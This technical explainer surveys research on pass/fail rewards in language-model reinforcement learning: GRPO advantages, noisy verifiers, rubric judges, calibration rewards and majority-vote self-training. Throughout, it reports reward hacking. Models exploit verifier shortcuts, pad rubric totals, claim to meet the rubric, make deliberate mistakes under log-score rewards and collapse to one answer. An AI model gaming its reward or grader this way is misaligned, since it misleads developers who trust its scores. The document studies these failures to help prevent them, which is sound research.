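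A model can exploit a strict check by making fewer claims. If each claim is independently correct 95% of the time, a response with 20 claims passes 36% of the time and one with five claims passes 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the model wrote very short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was 0.001, and that a penalty of 0.003 prevented this. However, they also list 0.001 as the setting for the successful 8B run, so the safe value may depend on the model.

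### GRPO cancels the size of the reward

Limiting the reward to 0 or 1 does not by itself limit how hard GRPO pushes. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, rewards of 0 and 100 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the advantages for a group in which a share p of the answers pass:

advantage of a pass = √((1 − p) / p)

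advantage of a fail = −√(p / (1 − p))

| Answers that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare pass therefore has a large effect. This is useful when the model has just solved a hard problem for the first time. But if the one pass among 16 answers is a mistake by the verifier, the wrong answer gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. GRPO reduces the effect by limiting the size of each update, but the same mistake can recur in later updates.

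Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty. In the earlier example, with a pass rate of 40% and β = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.49, so dividing by it has the same effect as roughly halving β. If each round of training finds the exact solution, Mroueh's formula gives a pass rate of 97.5% after one round and more than 99.99% after two. Without the division, the pass rate after one round is 83%. The relative probabilities of the passing answers still don't change, because every pass in a group has the same advantage.

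Removing the division does not protect a graded score from exploitation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on scores from preference reward models, using a version of GRPO without the division. The scores kept rising, but performance on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the model's counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

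Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by adding yes-or-no penalties to the graded score. During training, another language model listed habits that seemed to raise the reward model's scores, and each response lost half a point for every one it showed. This raised the final creative writing score from 54.8 to 60.5. They also note that developers can train for much longer on verifiable rewards, such as unit tests, than on preference scores. This difference doesn't show that two reward levels are safer than many, because unit tests also measure something more definite than preference models do.

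### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse both errors in a simplified model of GRPO without a KL penalty. They find that the direction of learning depends on

J = share of right answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass

J is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass, so if 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones pass, J is 0.6. The average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers gradually disappear when J is positive, and verifier errors only slow this down, but wrong answers take over when J is negative. If the verifier fails right answers and passes wrong ones at the same rate ε, J equals 1 − 2ε, which is also the factor by which random flips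 at that rate shrink a preference. In experiments on Python problems with a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

This result depends on all wrong answers being about equally likely to pass. Suppose right answers pass 90% of the time and most wrong answers pass 5% of the time, but one wrong answer in 20 uses a shortcut that always passes. Overall, about 10% of wrong answers pass, so J starts at about 0.8. But the shortcut passes more often than right answers do, so training favours it over them. As it spreads, the share of wrong answers that pass rises towards 100%, and J eventually becomes negative. A low error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading.

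Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested different patterns of error on short programming problems. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for the share of three unit tests each program passed, and corrupted some of the test results. When they inverted every result for a whole group of answers, final performance stayed within one percentage point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, although the uncertainty was larger than these differences. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

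Inverting every result in a group reverses every advantage, but the average update is still in the right direction if this happens less than half the time. Errors in individual results can instead scramble the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group errors and 0.864 with individual errors, compared with 0.900 for training without these errors. Most of these settings had only a few runs.

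Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass, and these real judges made less convenient errors. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The smaller judge recognised more than 90% of the passing results but also accepted many failing ones.

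Wrong answer keys can do more harm than random verifier errors, because they reward the same wrong answer every time a question comes up. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training only on wrong answers gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required format. Earlier research had suggested that models could learn mathematics almost as well from incorrect answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang rechecked one of the datasets behind that claim and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed those answers before measuring the drop in accuracy.

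Fewer errors did less damage, with a loss of 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong. Methods designed to correct noisy rewards did not help much, partly because they assume that errors are random. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 human-written examples of turning questions into database queries and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5–12%.

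### Adding up small verdicts

For open-ended tasks, developers often give an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the user to see a doctor". If the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet and the reward is the weighted total, each verdict is pass/fail but the reward is graded, which makes it more informative than a single verdict. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), rewarding only the final answer gave no useful signal for most groups, and an overall rating was noisy. Rewarding the total of yes-or-no criteria led to the best results on a broad test of knowledge.

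But a model can exploit the total even when it can't exploit the size of any single verdict. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With a weak training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. A common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response satisfied only one part. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

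Even the stronger judge couldn't make up for a poor rubric. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the answers from before training. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so the answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of this problem to adding scores together. After a four-billion-parameter model was trained on a weighted total of medical criteria, its score on similar criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which measured whether the answer suited the patient's situation, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

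When a reward adds up the scores for separate criteria, a response can make up for missing the crucial advice by including easy extras. The paper's alternative is to group related criteria and give credit only if the response meets every criterion in a group. Suppose a group has two easy criteria, each of which the model meets 90% of the time, and a hard one, which it meets 20% of the time. If the model meets them independently, raising the success rate on the hard criterion to 30% adds 0.081 to the group's average reward, while raising the rate on an easy one to 100% adds only 0.018. Under a simple average of the three criteria, either improvement would add 0.033.

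Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost score, while making the answers 42% shorter did not help. The full method also withholds a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the ordinary ones, better than the weighted total on both but well below the untrained model on the doctors' criteria.

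An even stricter reward requires a response to meet every criterion in the rubric. For instruction following, *AdvancedIF* (2025) compares this all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of criteria met. The all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for the fraction and 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two. The paper suggests that errors on individual criteria made the fraction noisier, but notes that the all-or-nothing reward matches how the benchmark scores answers.

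The middle grades of a single criterion may also be unreliable. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) found that AI judges agreed less with one another and with human experts about "partially satisfied" than about the other grades, so it converted the three grades to two before training.

Cole (2026) argues in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* for keeping at least three grades, because pass/fail verdicts can hide changes in a model. If the pass mark is 0.7, a response whose underlying score moves from 0.2 to 0.6 fails both times, but a middle grade could reveal the change. Cole constructed 14 distortions that moved scores towards or away from the pass mark. None changed the pass/fail verdicts, and three grades revealed all of them. A third grade makes exploitation easier to notice but doesn't remove the incentive for it, so a developer could record three grades for monitoring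 and still train on pass/fail verdicts. No number of grades would reveal flattery that raised the scores on every criterion in the same pattern as a real improvement.

### When every answer fails

The main drawback of a pass/fail reward is that the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all pass or all fail. The next table shows how often this happens when the answers pass or fail independently.

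| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 16 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |

Stricter rewards make this more common. If a model meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all ten only 11% of the time. A graded reward would distinguish an answer that meets nine criteria from one that meets two, but an all-or-nothing reward gives both 0. Rad and colleagues point out that training on pass/fail rewards can't start if the model never produces a passing answer. Larger groups help when passes are rare but possible. Partial credit can give the model something to learn from before its first pass, but it also lets the model collect easy points again.

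The signal can also disappear when every answer gets full marks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that learned to claim that its answers were correct and met the rubric. A judge told to ignore such claims regraded the responses that contained them, and their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one point in training, all eight answers earned full marks in 41% of groups, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones in those groups.

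Verifier errors matter most on hard problems, where real passes are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 91% of passes are then wrong answers, even though J is 0.99. If the errors are random, they reward a different wrong answer each time, and the right answer still gains on average. But if the verifier always accepts the same shortcut, that shortcut will often be the only pass in its group and receive the largest possible advantage.

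## What does a pass/fail reward do to a model's confidence?

Even with a perfect verifier, a pass/fail reward encourages a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 on average. (Chen and colleagues' reward avoided this problem by letting "I don't know" pass.)

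A pass/fail reward doesn't depend on any confidence level the model states, so training neither directly rewards overconfidence nor corrects it.

### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why models still present falsehoods as facts. The problem starts in pretraining, because some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. They expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but that would lower its score on most tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

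OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone, although it made nearly three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

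Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points, so an 80% answer earns 0.2 on average and a 70% answer loses 0.2.

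Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) present a later version of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showing how ordinary grading can discourage improvements. They had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so it would lower scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

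The argument is mainly about benchmarks, but the incentive is the same when the grade is a training reward. A model trained with a single threshold learns only when to answer. With a threshold of 75%, it answers whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and a user can't tell which.

### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence along with each answer. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

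reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0.75 at 50% confidence, while a wrong answer loses 1 at full confidence and 0.25 at 50%.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² penalizes misreporting. It is zero when the stated confidence is honest, so an honest report earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model reports 20% confidence, but loses 0.6 if it reports certainty. RLCR therefore still rewards guessing, but only if the model reports low confidence in the guess.

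*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that RLCR belongs to the same family as the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. Stating 70% confidence is like answering at every threshold below 70% and saying "I don't know" at every threshold above it. The RLCR reward equals the weighted average of the resulting scores over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t) on threshold t.

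### What happened in the experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed in with several irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. With RLCR, the model wrote its reasoning and answer, discussed what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. The researchers trained a separate model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

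The table gives accuracy followed by expected calibration error. The unfamiliar datasets cover subjects that differ from the training questions.

| Test | Before training | Pass/fail reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets, after HotpotQA training | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
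| Five unfamiliar datasets, after mathematics training | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

Pass/fail training reduced calibration error on HotpotQA and mathematics, but mainly because the model became more accurate while staying overconfident. After HotpotQA training, it stated a confidence above 90% for almost every answer. Its calibration errors in the table, 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the unfamiliar datasets, equal its error rates, as they would if it always claimed 100% confidence. On the unfamiliar datasets, accuracy barely improved and calibration got worse.

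Low calibration error alone doesn't show that the RLCR model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it had reported 62% confidence for every HotpotQA question, its Brier score would have been about 0.24. Its actual score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 after pass/fail training. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from lowering the average confidence, and less from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one, the RLCR model gave the right answer higher confidence about 69% of the time (counting ties as half), while the pass/fail model did no better than chance.

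The pass/fail model was never trained to state its confidence, but asking it to analyse its uncertainty first only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis, when its responses were only slightly longer than the pass/fail model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward, not the extra reasoning.

Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. The model matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, but when they later told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. The abstention reward had taught it only to judge whether its chance of being right was above 50%, not to estimate probabilities across the full range.

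In one attempt to improve RLCR, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 example analyses of uncertainty before the mathematics training. This lowered the calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so much of the loss came from a habit learned in mathematics training rather than from lost knowledge.

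### When a deliberate mistake pays

The Brier score works in RLCR because its penalty has a limit. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but adding it to a correctness reward can make wrong answers worthwhile. A right answer then earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), so an honest report earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model could instead earn 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

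| Chance of being right | RLCR | RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberate mistake earns a higher expected reward whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same problem below 50%, so a bounded penalty isn't enough by itself. The reward for being right must be at least as large as any extra calibration penalty that being right can bring. A right answer given with almost no confidence has a Brier penalty of nearly 1, which the one point for correctness offsets. The logarithmic penalty has no limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can always offset it.

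Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score. But the logarithmic score caused no collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and calibration error was 0.07, both slightly worse than with RLCR.

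Tan and colleagues found that models could also learn this behaviour on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and measured accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
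| Logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As expected from the arithmetic, the model gave up most often on hard questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The logarithmic score and the doubled Brier penalty both reduced accuracy to almost zero on a dataset of difficult mathematics problems, but neither did much harm on the original HotpotQA questions. A developer who tested one of these rewards on a single dataset could easily miss the loss of accuracy.

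Clipping the model's stated confidence offers a way to keep the logarithmic score. Tan and colleagues gave the score about a fifth of its usual weight, so a deliberate mistake can raise the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 0.5%. Accuracy stayed close to that of pass/fail training. Clipping confidence to between 0.5% and 99.5% would remove the remaining incentive to make mistakes on purpose.

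### Why one bit is enough

RLCR's reward can take many values, but the verifier still supplies only one bit per answer, right or wrong. Pass/fail training used the same bits but had no confidence report to score against them.

One bit is enough because it works like a sampled bit. Over many similar questions, the average squared error is lowest when the model states the share it gets right, so no one has to label any single answer "70% likely". (A majority label would not work this way, because voting pushes the probability towards 0 or 1.)

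The pass/fail results also have to be accurate. If a verifier flips 10% of its results at random, a model that is right 90% of the time will pass only 82% of the time, and RLCR will teach it to state 82% confidence. Tan and colleagues list such errors as a limitation of their work. Damani and colleagues used only math problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

### How well RLCR carries over

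Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, the calibration error was 0.38 after pass/fail training and 0.09 after RLCR. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered the error only from 0.36 to 0.23 on HotpotQA, and from 0.29 to 0.17 on unfamiliar datasets.

Tan and colleagues' results also support RLCR, which kept accuracy close to that of pass/fail training and calibrated Qwen2.5-3B well on mathematics. But they found that even a reward with the right incentives can be hard to learn from. One hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores never makes a deliberate mistake worthwhile, yet training with it reached only 33% accuracy on the easier questions in the difficult mathematics dataset, compared with 53% for pass/fail training.

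Calibration may also fail to transfer between subjects. In *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), researchers used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B's calibration on mathematics problems. The model stayed well calibrated on another mathematics test but was much less well calibrated on factual questions until they adapted it using unlabelled questions from the factual test.

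Other work in 2026 changes how the model learns to report its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the confidence report separately because the two goals can push the model's parameters in conflicting directions.

### Repairing confidence after training

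A developer could instead train a model on a pass/fail reward and estimate its confidence afterwards. Damani and colleagues tested this by training a second seven-billion-parameter model to read each question and solution and predict whether the answer was right. They trained one version with logarithmic loss and another with the Brier score. They also tried a linear probe, which is a simple formula that predicts correctness from the first model's internal activations. Finally, they tried using the average probability that the first model assigned to the words of its answer.

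The table gives the calibration error of each method.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar, after HotpotQA | Mathematics | Unfamiliar, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail model's own report | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
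| Probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On questions like those in training, the classifiers repaired most of the damage. In mathematics, they matched RLCR's calibration error and ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. On unfamiliar datasets, the better classifier had only slightly higher calibration error than RLCR but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also required training and running a second large model. The results favour RLCR most clearly when the model will face new kinds of questions.

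Rescaling the stated confidence is easier but can do much less. If a model reports 95% for every answer, a formula can lower them all to 63%, but that doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. The right correction also depends on the dataset. Reporting 63% would be underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where Damani and colleagues' models got about 90% of the questions right.

A better repair uses information in the model's activations that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict, from Qwen3-14B's activations just before it wrote each answer, whether the answer would be right. On another factual dataset, EntityQuestions, the probe had a calibration error of 0.014, compared with 0.529 for the model's stated confidence. On SimpleQA, the errors were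 0.075 and 0.661.

This probe transferred much better than Damani and colleagues' probe, perhaps because its test was easier. Xi and colleagues trained it on one set of factual questions and tested it on others, while Damani and colleagues trained theirs on HotpotQA and tested it on subjects that included mathematics and science. The choice of layer may also matter, since Damani and colleagues used the last layer, whereas Xi and colleagues used a middle one and found that transfer got worse closer to the output. On mathematics problems, their probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

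Xi and colleagues then taught the model to state the probe's estimates itself. They replaced the confidence stated in its sampled responses with the probe's score and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the edited text. On unfamiliar factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

They also tried labelling each question with the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. This share estimated accuracy better than the probe's score did, but it made a worse training label. Xi and colleagues suggest that it includes variation that the model's activations don't reflect, so the model could only memorise it. When they discarded some of the probe's detail by replacing each response's score with the average for its question, the calibration error fell further, to 0.099.

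Averaging lost little because the probe was much better at predicting which questions the model could answer than which of its answers to a question was right. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher only 65% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest worked about as well as taking a majority vote among the model's answers.

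## What happens when a model's own majority vote is the reward?

A majority vote among a model's own answers can replace the answer key during training. Accuracy rises at first, often about as fast as with correct labels, because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single answer. But this training rewards agreement, and in long runs some models have learned to give the same answer to every question.

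Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call this method self-rewarded training. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to each question in a batch. Shafayat and colleagues used 32 responses to each of 16 questions.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one for each question.
3. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
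4. A reinforcement learning update makes the matching responses more likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

### Two questions and their leading answers

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 55% of the time. On a second question, it gives the correct answer 35% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) applies the KL formula to majority-vote rewards. If each round starts from the latest model and finds the exact solution, it multiplies the odds of the leading answer by exp(1/β), which is 2.72 at β = 1. The leading answer is correct on the first question and wrong on the second.

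| Rounds | First question: correct answer | Second question: correct answer | Second question: leading wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| 1 | 77% | 20% | 69% |
| 2 | 90% | 9% | 86% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 94% |

Training makes the model more certain of whichever answer was ahead. He et al. prove that the probability of the answer that starts ahead approaches 100% if it keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more likely. Real updates are smaller than those in the table, but they go in the same direction.

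The KL penalty can stop this process if it always measures distance from the original model. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that, with a fixed reference model and rewards that aren't rescaled, solving the problem exactly a second time gives the same result as the first. The second question would then stay at 20% and 69%. The correct answer still becomes less likely, but repeated updates alone don't eliminate it.

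Luck also matters early on. With 32 responses to the second question, the correct answer wins the vote roughly a quarter of the time, and training then moves towards it. After one round like the one in the table, the correct answer wins less than 0.1% of the time.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in Llama-3.2-3B trained with TTRL, which applies the same reward to a test's unlabelled questions. On the MATH-500 problems that the model ended up getting wrong or solving less often, the correct answer's share of the votes fell from about 58% at the start to almost none in the final third of training.

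### Voters that share their weights

A model's 32 responses all come from the same weights, so, unlike answers from independent annotators, most of them share any mistake the model usually makes. On the second question, sampling more responses would make the majority vote wrong more often.

Training on the majority vote also changes the model that produces the votes. Each update makes the next vote more unanimous, so agreement gradually stops being evidence that an answer is correct. Human annotation doesn't have this problem, because training a model on the annotators' majority verdict doesn't make them agree with one another more.

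Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, measured this while training Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Agreement, the share of responses that gave the most common answer, rose much faster with voted labels than with true ones. Accuracy didn't rise to match, and it levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit.

### Early gains and later collapse

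Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 mathematics problems from MATH, 17,398 from the harder DAPO dataset, and 919 from past AIME competitions. They tested it on other competition problems. At its best, self-rewarded training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy in all three cases. On MATH and AIME, it matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers.

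On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached by training with true answers, and then fell sharply. At the same time, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The responses had become almost random text followed by a standard final answer that hardly depended on the question. The same thing happened on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

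He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of responses, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to every question. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other responses to each question also ended in 0.

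The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model could keep reasoning correctly, ignore that reasoning in its answer, and still get full reward. Answering 0 to everything is an optimal strategy under this reward. Once every response ends in 0, the rewards give no signal that could undo the collapse.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) explains how one answer can spread across unrelated questions. When an answer wins a vote, the update makes the model more likely to give it on that question. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, the update can also make that answer more likely on the others. In an experiment on 64 multiple-choice questions in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a collapsed model favoured the same letter on every question and had an accuracy of 12%.

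Small datasets are safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its answers to nearly every problem became unanimous, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that this happened quickly enough to stop the updates before the model learned a shortcut that worked on all the problems. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still differ, so the updates continue.

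Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. Across Lin and colleagues' experiments, 21.6% of problems got worse during training, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, yet its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so it must still have solved many of the worsened problems some of the time. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems, because its most common answer was usually right from the start.

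### Why wrong votes can still help

Training a model on its own majority vote can sometimes teach it to solve problems that it usually gets wrong, which could not happen if training only strengthened each question's leading answer. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards and tested it on 134 hard problems it had not trained on. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would explain.

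Wilson and colleagues argue that the table of two questions leaves out the rest of the batch. A single update combines the gradients from hundreds of questions and changes weights they all share. In their measurements, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels add up.

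As a simplification, suppose every question, even a mislabelled one, contributes 1 unit in a useful direction that all questions share. Suppose also that 30% of the questions are mislabelled, and that each of these adds an error of 5 units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their combined size grows only with the square root of their number.

| Questions in the batch | Useful signal | Total error, unrelated directions | Total error, same direction |
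|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 27 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 274 | 15,000 |

As the batch grows, the error falls from 27% of the signal to under 3% if the individual errors are unrelated, but stays at 150% if they all point the same way.

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues recorded a compressed gradient for every response. This let them calculate the update any set of labels would have produced from the same responses. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

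Even two updates based on true labels differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions in half and compared a voted update from one half with a true-label update from the other. As a benchmark, they compared the true-label updates from the two halves. They also estimated the cosine between voted and true-label updates for an unlimited batch.

| Model | True labels against true labels | Voted labels against true labels | Estimate for an unlimited batch |
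|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. On all five models, voted updates agreed with true-label updates about as well as true-label updates agreed with each other.

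The comparison covers only questions that the model answered correctly in some responses but not others. It leaves out questions that the model always got wrong. On those, true labels give no signal, but a vote always picks a wrong answer and rewards it.

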